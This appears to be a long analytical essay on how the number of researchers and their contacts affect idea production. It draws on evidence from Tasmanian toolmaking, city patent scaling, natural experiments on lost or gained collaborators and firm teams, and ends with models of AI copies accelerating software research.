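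The result depends on the kind of problem. An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts found that better-connected groups did better at a puzzle in which players searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Derex and Boyd explain that players could jump between any two points on that map, so a group stuck in the wrong place could find a better one in a single move. In the remedy game, players had to work through a series of less rewarding steps before reaching a better solution. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that later progress required two separate lines of work, and they gave players exact recipes for one another's discoveries. They expect that outside the laboratory very isolated groups would lose skills, as in Henrich's model, and that some intermediate degree of contact is best.

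Later modelling supports this expectation. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that progress was fastest when a population was moderately divided. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019), better-connected groups became more proficient but knew fewer different skills. Proficiency jumped when people had about five contacts each. These studies suggest that adding contacts can speed up progress to a point and slow it beyond that. A formula in which ideas rise steadily with k cannot describe this pattern.

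### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. They objected to the model on the grounds that people in small societies rarely learn by copying the best person available. Many studies suggest that they learn mostly from their parents. In simulations, population size had no effect on skill if everyone copied a parent or adopted the most common behaviour, and had an effect only within a certain range if people copied somebody at random. They also argued that a group that loses its best toolmakers can practise more or trade with its neighbours instead of giving up the tool.

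Henrich had partly anticipated this. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation gives a rate of change p times as large, with the same critical number. Population would then have an effect even if people learned from experts only occasionally, though this assumes that children on average match their parents' skill. If p is zero, population has no effect, as in the simulations. Vaesen and colleagues cite a study of Siberian hunter-gatherers in which people learned first from their parents and then refined their skills in several other ways, including copying those who did well.

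The Tasmanian record is also weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still did harder things, such as weaving baskets, building bark canoes and making necklaces of pierced shells. If that is right, they did not lose their most difficult skills first, which the model requires. Archaeologists also disagree about whether the old fish bones came from human meals or from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that the absence of fishing gear is just as puzzling if Tasmanians never had it, but in that case it would not be an example of forgetting a skill.

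To test the model more broadly, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had compared population with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Population predicted complexity in two of them, Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing societies. The other six mostly pointed to environmental risk, the danger that food will run out. People tend to make more specialised and elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

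The type of society seems to matter. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger groups tended to have more kinds of tool and more complex ones. However, *Tool use as adaptation* recounts a study by some of the same researchers which found that risk was a better predictor than population size among hunter-gatherers in western North America. One possible reason for the difference is specialisation. A large farming village can support a full-time blacksmith, who gets far more practice than someone who has to master every skill. Vaesen and colleagues point out that this would produce more complex tools in larger societies even though each craft had fewer people to learn from. Neither of the two supportive studies controlled for specialisation.

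Supporters of Henrich's model can reasonably answer the hunter-gatherer evidence by arguing that a census does not measure N. Members of a small band may learn from many other bands, so the number of people who share skills can differ greatly from the number who share a language or territory. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) modeled how far the effective number can differ from the head count in theory. If a few people teach many others, the effective number is much smaller than the head count, while some networks of close-knit groups with a few long-distance ties have the opposite effect. The BaYaka, Central African foragers, use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in one study knew all of them, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022). The paper suggests that BaYaka camps, which have separate knowledge but exchange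 visitors, resemble the partly connected groups in the laboratory.

But this reply makes the model harder to test. Whenever a small population has complex tools, a supporter can say it must have had many outside contacts, and nobody can check unless the contacts have been measured separately. Only Kline and Boyd measured them separately, and their measure had just two values.

Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanian data support Henrich's model. In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), Read and Andersson maintain that the model works only if the best people are implausibly skilled, and that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour the risk explanation. They accept that population and complexity are related under some conditions, but not through Henrich's mechanism.

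Simulations suggest that population and contact each predict little without the other. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) modelled camps over the past 120,000 years. The correlation between population size and cultural complexity was 0.27 when camps rarely adopted ideas from distant camps, 0.43 when they did so at a medium rate, and 0.47 at a high rate. This supports the idea that a larger population is more useful when its members can learn from one another. However, the simulation included that kind of learning by design, so the result is not independent evidence that prehistoric people learned this way.

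### From toolmakers to researchers

The laboratory studies show that contact can speed up or slow down progress even when the number of people stays the same. They provide little evidence of how large this effect is in a field with thousands of researchers. The groups had at most 16 members, and the tasks took one session. The experimenters also knew what there was to find, whereas researchers starting work on two competing designs don't know whether the designs will eventually fit together.

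Researchers also have different incentives from the players in the remedy game, who earned more by copying whatever scored best. A scientist gets little credit for repeating a colleague's result, so she has a reason to try another approach. But funding agencies can encourage copying if they favour whichever approach is ahead. The experiment therefore applies best to fields where everybody knows the leading method, small improvements to it bring quick rewards, and an alternative would take years to catch up.

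Henrich's model depends on how well people can copy. A published proof or design survives even if nobody practises it, so modern research as a whole is probably far above the critical number. Skills that are hard to write down, such as running a difficult experiment, are more like net-making, and a small speciality could still lose them. If the copying loss is zero, the formula gives a λ of about 0.10 for 10,000 people and 0.07 for a million. These values are very low because everyone in the model works on the same skill and only the best result counts, which is an extreme form of duplication. The model leaves out the new problems that a growing research community also takes up.

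When a skill is hard to pass on, as in the knot-tying experiment, the greater danger is that people with too few contacts lose it. When exact copying is easy, as in the remedy game and perhaps in networks of AI agents, the greater danger is that everyone settles on the same approach too early.

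## Since 2007: evidence from cities and from researchers whose contacts changed

A large city brings together far more people than any laboratory experiment. If contact between people produces ideas, city residents should have more ideas per head than residents of a small town, because each meets more people. In the comparisons below, N is the population of a city or country.

### Patents and city size

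Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared metropolitan areas, each a core city and the surrounding places from which people commute to it. Across 331 such areas in the United States in 2001, the number of new patents was proportional to N^1.27, where N is population, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent of 1.25 to 1.29. An area with twice the population of another therefore tends to have 2.4 times as many new patents, or 21 per cent more per resident, and one with ten times the population about 19 times as many.

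Other features of cities have exponents above, below or close to 1.

| Measure | Exponent | Change per resident when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Private research employment (US) | 1.34 | 27% more |
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Inventors (US) | 1.25 | 19% more |
| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total employment (US) | 1.01 | 1% more |
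| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations (US) | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

Exponents for wealth, invention and crime mostly fall between 1.1 and 1.3, and Bettencourt and colleagues took this as a sign that one social process lies behind all of them. They also calculated that if a city's resources for growth scale with such an exponent, and so rise faster than its population, the population becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the *Doomsday* formula. The city can put this off only through major innovations, and each has to come sooner than the last.

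This argument uses a comparison of different cities in one year to infer what happens when a single city grows. Anyone who reads 1.27 as an estimate of λ also assumes that it describes a whole country or the whole world.

### Deriving the exponent from contacts

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, derived an exponent from contacts between residents. As a resident moves about, she covers a strip of ground and meets the people in it, so the number she meets depends on the city's density. If a meeting produces the same average output in every city, total output is

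Y = G · N² / area

where G combines the average output of a meeting with the size of the strip. Bettencourt assumes that G does not depend on the size of the city, because people can only put so much effort into travelling and meeting.

He derives how area grows with population by assuming that residents can just afford to reach any part of the city. The cost of crossing the city rises with its diameter, which is proportional to the square root of its area. The benefit per resident is G·N/area. Setting this benefit equal to the cost makes area proportional to N^(2/3), so output is proportional to N^(4/3).

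This is too high, because people move along streets, not across open land. If each newcomer adds a length of street equal to the typical distance between neighbours, total street space is proportional to N · (area/N)^(1/2), or N^(5/6). Replacing land area with street space gives output proportional to N^(7/6), or about N^1.17, so output per resident rises by 12 per cent when a city's population doubles. Contacts per person, k, grow as N^(1/6). This exponent, about 0.17, is between the values of θ from Portuguese and Brazilian phone records, 0.12 and 0.19.

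The predicted exponent of 7/6 fits economic output fairly well, although Bettencourt's estimate for American metropolitan areas in 2006 is 1.126 ± 0.023, an interval that ends just below the prediction. It fits patents less well. In the model, people meet more often if their journeys wind more, but even if residents passed through every part of the city, the exponent would reach only 1.25, the bottom of the interval for patents. Something besides the number of meetings seems to raise patenting in large cities.

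In *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws*, Yang, Papachristos and Abrams (2017) propose a contact model in which people in larger cities are more likely to find the collaborators they need. Activities that need more collaborators should therefore increase more steeply with city size. They found strong support for this in data on seven types of crime.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose someone in a town of 100,000 has a 50 per cent chance of finding a given kind of specialist. In a city of 200,000, there are twice as many people to ask, so the chance is 75 per cent. The number of completed projects that need one specialist triples, because there are twice as many people and each is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The number that need three specialists rises almost sevenfold. But in a city of a million, nearly everyone finds the specialists they need, so doubling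 the population only roughly doubles the number of projects. Yang and colleagues likewise predict that no single exponent holds for cities of all sizes.

### Where inventors live

The review *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that researchers agree almost unanimously that human interaction makes economic and social output grow faster than city population. In Mindscape's *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self-Organizing Cities* (2026), Bettencourt still explains the exponents through networks of people. But for patents, one of the best early tests, which Bettencourt coauthored, found evidence against the simplest version of this view.

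Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007), in *Invention in the city*, used nearly 2.9 million American patents from 1980 to 2001 to compare two explanations for why large cities produce more patents per person. One was that inventors make up the same share of the population everywhere but each produce more patents in large cities, where they have more contacts. The other was that inventors are equally productive everywhere but make up a larger share of the population in large cities.

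The second explanation fitted much better. The number of inventors grew as N^1.24, while patents per inventor grew only as N^0.03. That exponent is not clearly different from zero, and it means only 2 per cent more patents per inventor when a city's population doubles. The number of links between co-inventors did not explain the pattern either, since doubling the links went with only about 77 per cent more patents.

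If inventors move to large cities, the exponent is not evidence about λ. Suppose a country has 2,000 inventors, one city of a million people and ten towns of 100,000 each. Each inventor produces one patent a year wherever they live. If inventors are spread in proportion to population, the city has 1,000 and each town has 100. If some then move to the city, so that it has 1,280 and each town has 72, patents become proportional to N^1.25, but the country still produces 2,000 a year.

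However, Bettencourt and colleagues counted people as inventors only if they obtained a patent. An engineer who gets her one patented idea from a neighbour therefore counts as an additional inventor, not a more productive one. Contact could raise the number of inventors in large cities without raising patents per inventor, so the finding shows where the difference between cities lies but not what causes it.

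Following individual inventors avoids part of this problem. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, studied Rochester, New York, after digital photography ruined the film company Kodak. The city's high-tech cluster shrank by 49 per cent. From 1996 to 2007, the productivity of inventors outside Kodak and outside photography fell by about 21 per cent relative to inventors in other cities.

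That is a large effect, but the decline of a city's main employer can harm local inventors in other ways, such as by reducing investment or the number of skilled suppliers. Moretti's estimate across all American clusters is much smaller. An inventor's output rises by roughly 0.07 per cent for each one per cent increase in the number of inventors in her field and city, or by about 5 per cent if the cluster doubles. If this is the effect of contact, it accounts for about a quarter of the amount by which the exponent for patents exceeds 1.

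### City boundaries, statistics and other countries

The exponent also depends on how a city's boundary is drawn. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes a study of England and Wales that tried alternative boundaries and found exponents only slightly different from 1, although another study found an exponent of about 1.15 for economic output in Dutch cities. *Simulating Urban Scaling with an Term Linkages Network of a University* (2023) cites work by Louf and Barthelemy in which an exponent moved from above 1 to below 1.

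Any boundary also leaves out contacts with people outside it. Liang, Hidalgo and colleagues (2024), in *Intercity Connectivity and Urban Innovation*, point out that large cities tend to be at the centre of transport and communication networks. Some of the apparent effect of a city's population may therefore come from its links to other cities. This would still be an effect of contact, but a well-connected small town could share in it.

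In *Is This Scaling Nonlinear?* (2016), Leitão, Miotto and colleagues applied five models of the random variation between cities to 15 data sets. The choice of model strongly affected whether the data supported an exponent different from 1.

In the 2001 data, city population accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of patents, but much of that fit arises because almost any count of what people do is higher where there are more people. The same exponent and scatter imply that population accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in patents per resident. Two American cities of the same size can therefore differ in inventiveness far more than a typical large city differs from a typical small one.

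The United States may be an unusual case, since in many other rich countries inventors in large cities do not patent much more than those elsewhere. Broekel, Knuepling and Mewes (2023) note in *Boosting, sorting and complexity* that U.S. patenting rises especially steeply with city size for complex technologies, as the model of scarce collaborators would predict.

Patent counts also don't measure the quality of inventions. Mewes (2019) argues that the diversity of knowledge in large cities gives inventors more chances to combine ideas from rarely connected fields, and that such combinations are a source of breakthroughs. If large cities produce better patents as well as more of them, the exponent for patents understates their advantage.

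### Innovations by country since 1500

Patents allow comparisons over a few decades and mostly within single countries. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, assembled a much longer record. They used language models to pick out English Wikipedia articles about technological innovations and extract when and where each one first worked. Their list has 54,079 entries up to 1999, from a prehistoric hunting weapon to the mobile phone.

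Innovation has been far from proportional to population. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than 10 per cent of the world's people, produced half of its innovations. People in those countries produced at least nine times as many innovations per head as everyone else.

Kremer's explanation for such differences was that poverty makes people less productive as inventors. But Buera and colleagues found wide differences among rich countries too. Australia, Canada and Belgium became rich with few innovations of their own, while Switzerland, with a small population, had by far the most innovations per head among the major innovators. In regressions for 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 1999, neither population nor income per person explained much of the difference in innovations per head. The value of the stock market relative to the economy was a more consistent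 predictor, perhaps because shareholders are more willing than banks to finance risky projects.

The evidence over time is equally mixed. In the United States, population and innovations per head rose together for two centuries. In Britain, innovations per head have stagnated since the nineteenth century even though the population kept growing, and in Germany they declined after the 1930s.

The list has weaknesses. An innovation counts only if somebody has written an English article about it, and each article counts once, whether it describes the steam engine or a minor gadget. Buera and colleagues compared the list with patents and found no systematic advantage for English-speaking countries, but they could check only recent decades. If inventions from earlier centuries have been forgotten, especially outside Europe, the list would make innovation look more concentrated than it was.

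Even so, errors in the list are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. A country's population is evidently a poor measure of how many of its people are in a position to invent. The difference is weaker evidence against the view that ideas come from researchers, because the number of researchers per head also varies widely.

The findings offer some support for the idea that contact among innovators matters. Mathematics and literature are also far more geographically concentrated than population, even though mathematicians cannot patent theorems. Buera and colleagues conclude that creative people benefit from being near one another. In their model, slow access to foreign ideas accounts for about half of the variation in innovation between countries in the twentieth century. But the rise of Britain and the United States in the model comes mainly from higher research productivity at home,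 which covers everything from schooling to local contact.

### When a collaborator dies or loses her post

Comparisons between places can't isolate the effect of contact because places differ in too many other ways. Some events, however, have changed whom researchers could work with or learn from, for reasons unrelated to their research. From here on, N is the number of researchers.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. After the deaths, the co-authors' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to those of comparable scientists and did not recover. The decline depended more on how similar a co-author's research topics were to the dead scientist's than on how physically close the two had worked.

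For a star with 50 collaborators, a decline of this size is equivalent to losing about three average collaborators in addition to the star. A simple head count would record only the loss of the star. The study isolates the loss of an exceptional contact quite well, but a star also brings collaborators funding and influence, so the decline may not be due only to the loss of her ideas.

Less famous partners matter as well. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American tax records to patents and followed inventors whose co-inventors died young. Eight years later, the survivors had 15 per cent fewer citation-weighted patents than similar inventors and earned 4 per cent less. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. Partners in these teams seem to build up experience of working together that neither can easily replace with somebody new.

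In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best scientists and others lost none. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) compared the scientists who stayed, using records of all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those in departments with heavy losses did not become less productive than those in departments with no losses, even when the departed colleagues had been outstanding.

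The result was different for co-authors. In an earlier version of the study, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 17 per cent in chemistry. Waldinger (2010) found in *Quality Matters* that mathematics students taught by a weaker faculty were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals or become professors.

So losing a co-author affected an established scientist considerably, while the number of good colleagues nearby made little difference. This agrees with the patent evidence of Akcigit and colleagues, in which a better co-inventor mattered far more than a better inventor in the same firm. The k in a contact model therefore cannot simply be the number of people within reach. However, a dismissal also freed posts, laboratory space and students for those who stayed, and these gains could have offset the harm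 from losing local contact, so that no local effect appeared.

### When exchange stops

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries without removing anyone from their own departments. Scientists stopped receiving journals from the other side, and after the war Allied scientists kept Germans and Austrians out of international conferences and associations until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists in fields that had relied heavily on the best recent research from abroad with scientists in fields that had relied mostly on such research from home.

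After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of research reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent. A small number of sources therefore mattered most, which is hard to represent with a formula that counts every contact equally.

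Many scientists served in the war or worked for it, so N was not completely constant. But this would explain the result only if it disrupted scientists who used foreign research more than it disrupted their compatriots who did not. It is harder to say what kind of contact scientists lost, but much of it was access to journals, so the study is evidence about the spread of written knowledge at least as much as about conversation.

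In *Bar Talk* (2019), the economist Michael Andrews used the prohibition of alcohol in the United States to study conversation. Before the national ban, individual states outlawed alcohol at different dates. These laws closed the saloons where men met and talked in counties that had still allowed alcohol, but changed little in counties that were already dry.

After a state banned alcohol, its previously wet counties produced 8 to 18 per cent fewer patents a year than its dry ones. The fall was smaller among women and ethnic groups who seldom went to saloons, which suggests that the cause was lost conversation rather than general economic trouble. The fall was largest in the first three years, and patenting then mostly recovered as people found other places to meet. The lasting change was that inventors had different partners and worked on different kinds of technology.

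Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris provided a similar test among professional scientists, because managers moved laboratories to whatever space was free. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found that laboratories were 3.5 times as likely to work together if the moves put them in the same place. Existing collaborations continued after laboratories were separated. Laboratories also became more alike in their topics and reading when they shared a location, and less alike when they were separated. The convergence resembles the danger in Berliant and Fujita's model, in which partners who learn from each other gradually have less to exchange.

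### When newcomers arrive

What happened after the Soviet Union collapsed seems to contradict the idea that if losing contacts reduces output, gaining some should raise it. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely in isolation from each other, so the newcomers were strong in some fields and almost absent from others.

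In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet research. Those with the greatest overlap became less productive after 1992. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. Papers by Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States roughly made up for this loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that these émigrés greatly increased total output.

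The study mainly isolates the effect of competition for limited university posts and journal space. American universities did not create enough posts for all the newcomers, and leading journals did not print many more pages. If an immigrant takes a post that would otherwise have gone to an American, who then leaves research, the number of working mathematicians hardly rises. The result is therefore not good evidence that λ is close to zero, although it would imply that if taken at face value.

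In such conditions, contact can make every researcher more productive and still leave the existing ones with fewer publications. Suppose 100 mathematicians each write two good papers a year, and the journals have room for 200. Ten newcomers arrive, and the new ideas they bring raise everyone's output by 2 per cent. The mathematicians now write about 224 good papers a year, but the journals can still publish only 200. If the journals accept papers from both groups at the same rate, the original 100 mathematicians publish 182, which is 9 per cent fewer than before.

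The effects of crowding and contact also appeared together after eminent scientists died. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died prematurely. Former collaborators published much less in those fields, as the earlier study would predict. But scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from outside the field and drew on different earlier research. The stars had helped their collaborators while alive, but had apparently discouraged other scientists.

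Newcomers can have a very different effect if the field has room to grow. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied chemists who fled to the United States from Nazi Germany. In the émigrés' fields, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent relative to the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields. Chemical companies could hire more people when they saw profitable opportunities, whereas mathematics departments had roughly fixed budgets.

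The gain in chemistry may overstate the effect on invention as a whole, because the new inventors might otherwise have worked on something else. Still, the two migrations show why forecasters cannot take the effect of additional researchers from one historical case. Forecasters also have to state whether they expect equipment, funding and open problems to grow with the number of researchers.

### Teams and the size of firms

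Most of these studies concern contacts that researchers lost or gained by accident, but firms decide how many inventors to employ and who works with whom. In *Ideas and Firm Dynamics When It Takes Two to Tango* (2026), Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang used American patents from 1976 to 2018 to study how inventors' output depends on the number of co-workers. Over that period, the share of patents with more than one inventor rose from about half to 80 per cent. The inventors on about nine out of ten team patents worked for the same firm, so a firm's size largely determines how many possible partners an inventor has.

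In their model, each pair of inventors in a firm has its own productivity, drawn from a Pareto distribution like Kortum's. The firm knows how well every pair would work and assigns each inventor to her best match, or lets her work alone if that is better. The best of n draws again grows as n^u, where u measures how unequal the draws are.

Kim and colleagues estimate u at about 0.04 before 2000 and 0.07 afterwards. At the later value, doubling the number of inventors makes the best match about 5 per cent more productive. Adding an 11th inventor raises the best match's productivity by about 0.7 per cent, while adding a 101st raises it by 0.07 per cent, because she is unlikely to be a better partner than the best one already there.

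In Kim and colleagues' model, the gain from adding colleagues tapers even though an additional colleague takes up nobody's time. People often attribute such a taper to coordination, meaning the time that team members spend keeping one another informed and agreeing on what to do. This time can rise quickly, because the number of pairs grows faster than the team, and it would make the gain taper faster. It may also explain why the average team levels off at about three inventors however many the firm employs, although Kim and colleagues do not test this.

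Better matches did not raise output enough for patents to grow in proportion to the number of inventors. In firms that relied less on teams, patents grew as n^0.76, where n is the number of inventors, so doubling the inventors was associated with 69 per cent more patents but 15 per cent fewer per inventor. In firms that relied heavily on teams, the exponent was about 0.83 after 2000, so doubling was associated with 78 per cent more patents but 11 per cent fewer per inventor.

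Raw averages suggest the opposite, because patents per inventor are mostly higher in firms with more inventors and level off as firms get larger. The regressions follow the same firm as it grows or shrinks, so they leave out lasting differences between firms. A firm with better management or equipment may produce more patents per inventor and therefore hire more inventors. This kind of sorting could explain much of the advantage of large firms, as it does for cities.

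Like the city data, these estimates have the weakness of counting only inventors who obtained a patent that year. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2008 to 2018 with employment records that also cover inventors in years without a patent. The exponent fell to 0.35 for firms that relied less on teams and to about 0.52 for those that relied on them more, so output rose even less with the number of inventors than in the main estimates, though the benefit of teams was larger. When the researchers measured output by citations instead, teams gave no clear advantage of scale before 2000 and only a small one afterwards.

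Firms that use more teams may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of technology they work on, so the estimates do not prove that teamwork itself raised returns. In Kim and colleagues' data, 80 per cent of teams patented together only once. The close-knit partnerships that Jaravel, Petkova and Bell found valuable are therefore probably a minority, and doubling a firm's staff would not quickly create more of them.

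Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Large teams more often developed existing ideas, while small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited in place of earlier work. Neither kind of work is simply more productive, since a new idea may need years of development before anyone can use it.

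Hiring that benefits one firm can also reduce what others learn. In Kim and colleagues' model, small firms pass on a disproportionate share of useful knowledge to the rest of the economy. As teams became more valuable, large firms hired more of the inventors and small firms shrank. The estimated loss of innovative output from inventors working in the wrong firms rises in the model from 4 per cent before 2000 to 13 per cent afterwards. Recovering that output would require some inventors to move to small firms, where they would have fewer colleagues but other firms would learn more from their work.

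## Since 2017: counting AI systems as added researchers

The world's research workforce grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because researchers take decades to raise and educate. The operator of an AI model can add research labour much faster by starting more copies of it. In this section, N is research labour from people and AI copies together, measured in human researchers. A is the efficiency of AI software (the work it does per unit of computing power), except where the subject is technology as a whole.

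### How AI entered the equation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled production and research as sets of tasks that machines increasingly take over. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks hold back the rest, so the economists stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson built one of the first formal models of how quickly AI progress could speed up.

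In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024), Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira distinguished three roles for AI, which can make each researcher more productive, add to the number of researchers, or make innovation easier in general. These roles roughly correspond to a larger c, a larger N and a smaller β in the idea production function. If λ is one half, a tool that doubles every researcher's rate of discovery doubles progress, while one that doubles the number of researchers raises it by only 41 per cent. Almeida and colleagues simulated all three roles with American data and found that growth exploded only under unlikely combinations of parameters.

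### When better software supports more researchers

Suppose AI can do everything that a human AI researcher does, and the computing power for running copies is fixed. If better software halves the computing power that each copy needs, twice as many copies can run, so N is proportional to A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

(dA/dt)/A = h · A^(λ−β)

where h is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates without any more people or hardware. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement supports too few new copies to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth slows. The condition for acceleration is therefore

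λ/β > 1

Kremer's mechanism applies to AI systems, with computing power in place of land. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of a system, just as better farming let the same land feed more people.

Most technologies that contribute to their own improvement fall far short of the condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but the gain was so small that the feedback loop died out almost at once.

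The ratio λ/β determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but not how fast the software improves. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, and AI copies then suddenly raise research labour tenfold. After that, the number of copies grows in proportion to efficiency.

| λ | β | λ/β | Growth rate just after the jump | Change in growth rate with each doubling of efficiency | Years until efficiency has doubled ten times |
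|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2 times as high | +4% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 times as high | +7% | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 16 times as high | +15% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 2 times as high | −5% | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 times as high | −10% | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 16 times as high | −19% | 1.3 |

Without the jump, ten doublings at the old pace would take 6.3 years. With the jump and λ at 1.2, they take 1.3 years even though growth is slowing, less time than in the accelerating case with λ at 0.3. Over the first thousandfold improvement, the returns to simultaneous research can matter more than whether the loop sustains itself.

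### Whether copies add up as people do

Forecasters usually estimate λ/β for software by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, as economists do for whole countries. Because those staff were people, applying the estimate to AI assumes that an additional copy of an AI system contributes as much as an additional person did.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this assumption explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one measure of research effort, so they can use the record of human research to calibrate the effect of AI.

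The assumption is more plausible for β than for λ, because how fast ideas get harder to find depends largely on the field, whereas λ depends on how the researchers choose projects and share results. Suppose λ and β are both 0.6 for human researchers, so that the measured ratio of λ to β is 1. The ratio for AI could still be lower or higher. If copies of one model tend to pursue the same leads and their λ is only 0.3, the ratio is 0.5 and growth slows. If they share findings so well that their λ is 0.9, the ratio is 1.5 and growth accelerates.

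One reason to expect a higher λ for AI is that copies of a model are all equally able. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent loss from simultaneous research to hiring less able people as research expands. That half of the loss would not apply to copies of a model.

Simple head counts also treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which tens of thousands of people analysed positions and voted on moves against Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player. Four world-class players suggested moves to them,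 but Kasparov still won. Voting is only one way to combine ideas, but the game shows that neither numbers nor communication guarantees a better result than one very capable person's.

### Estimates for software

The measured return to research, λ/β, is much higher for software than for the economy as a whole, where it is about 0.3. *Estimating Idea Production*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025) each estimated the ratio for particular kinds of software. Tadepalli compares their results with a new estimate of how efficiently trained AI models run.

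| Estimate | Kind of software | Central λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether the loop would accelerate or slow down. The central values also depend on which kind of efficiency the researcher measures. Most earlier work used the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, but Tadepalli argues that the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

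Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from prices. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, inferred that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. This figure comes from a few freely available models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading AI laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07. On this estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling.

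The efficiency estimates vary by a factor of more than ten. One of the four comes from a separate study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI systems with and without later innovations. They attributed all but a factor of 2.6 of a roughly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on model size. The remaining factor amounts to only 9 per cent a year. If that were the relevant rate, the loop would be nowhere near sustaining itself.

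### Fifteen per cent per point of capability

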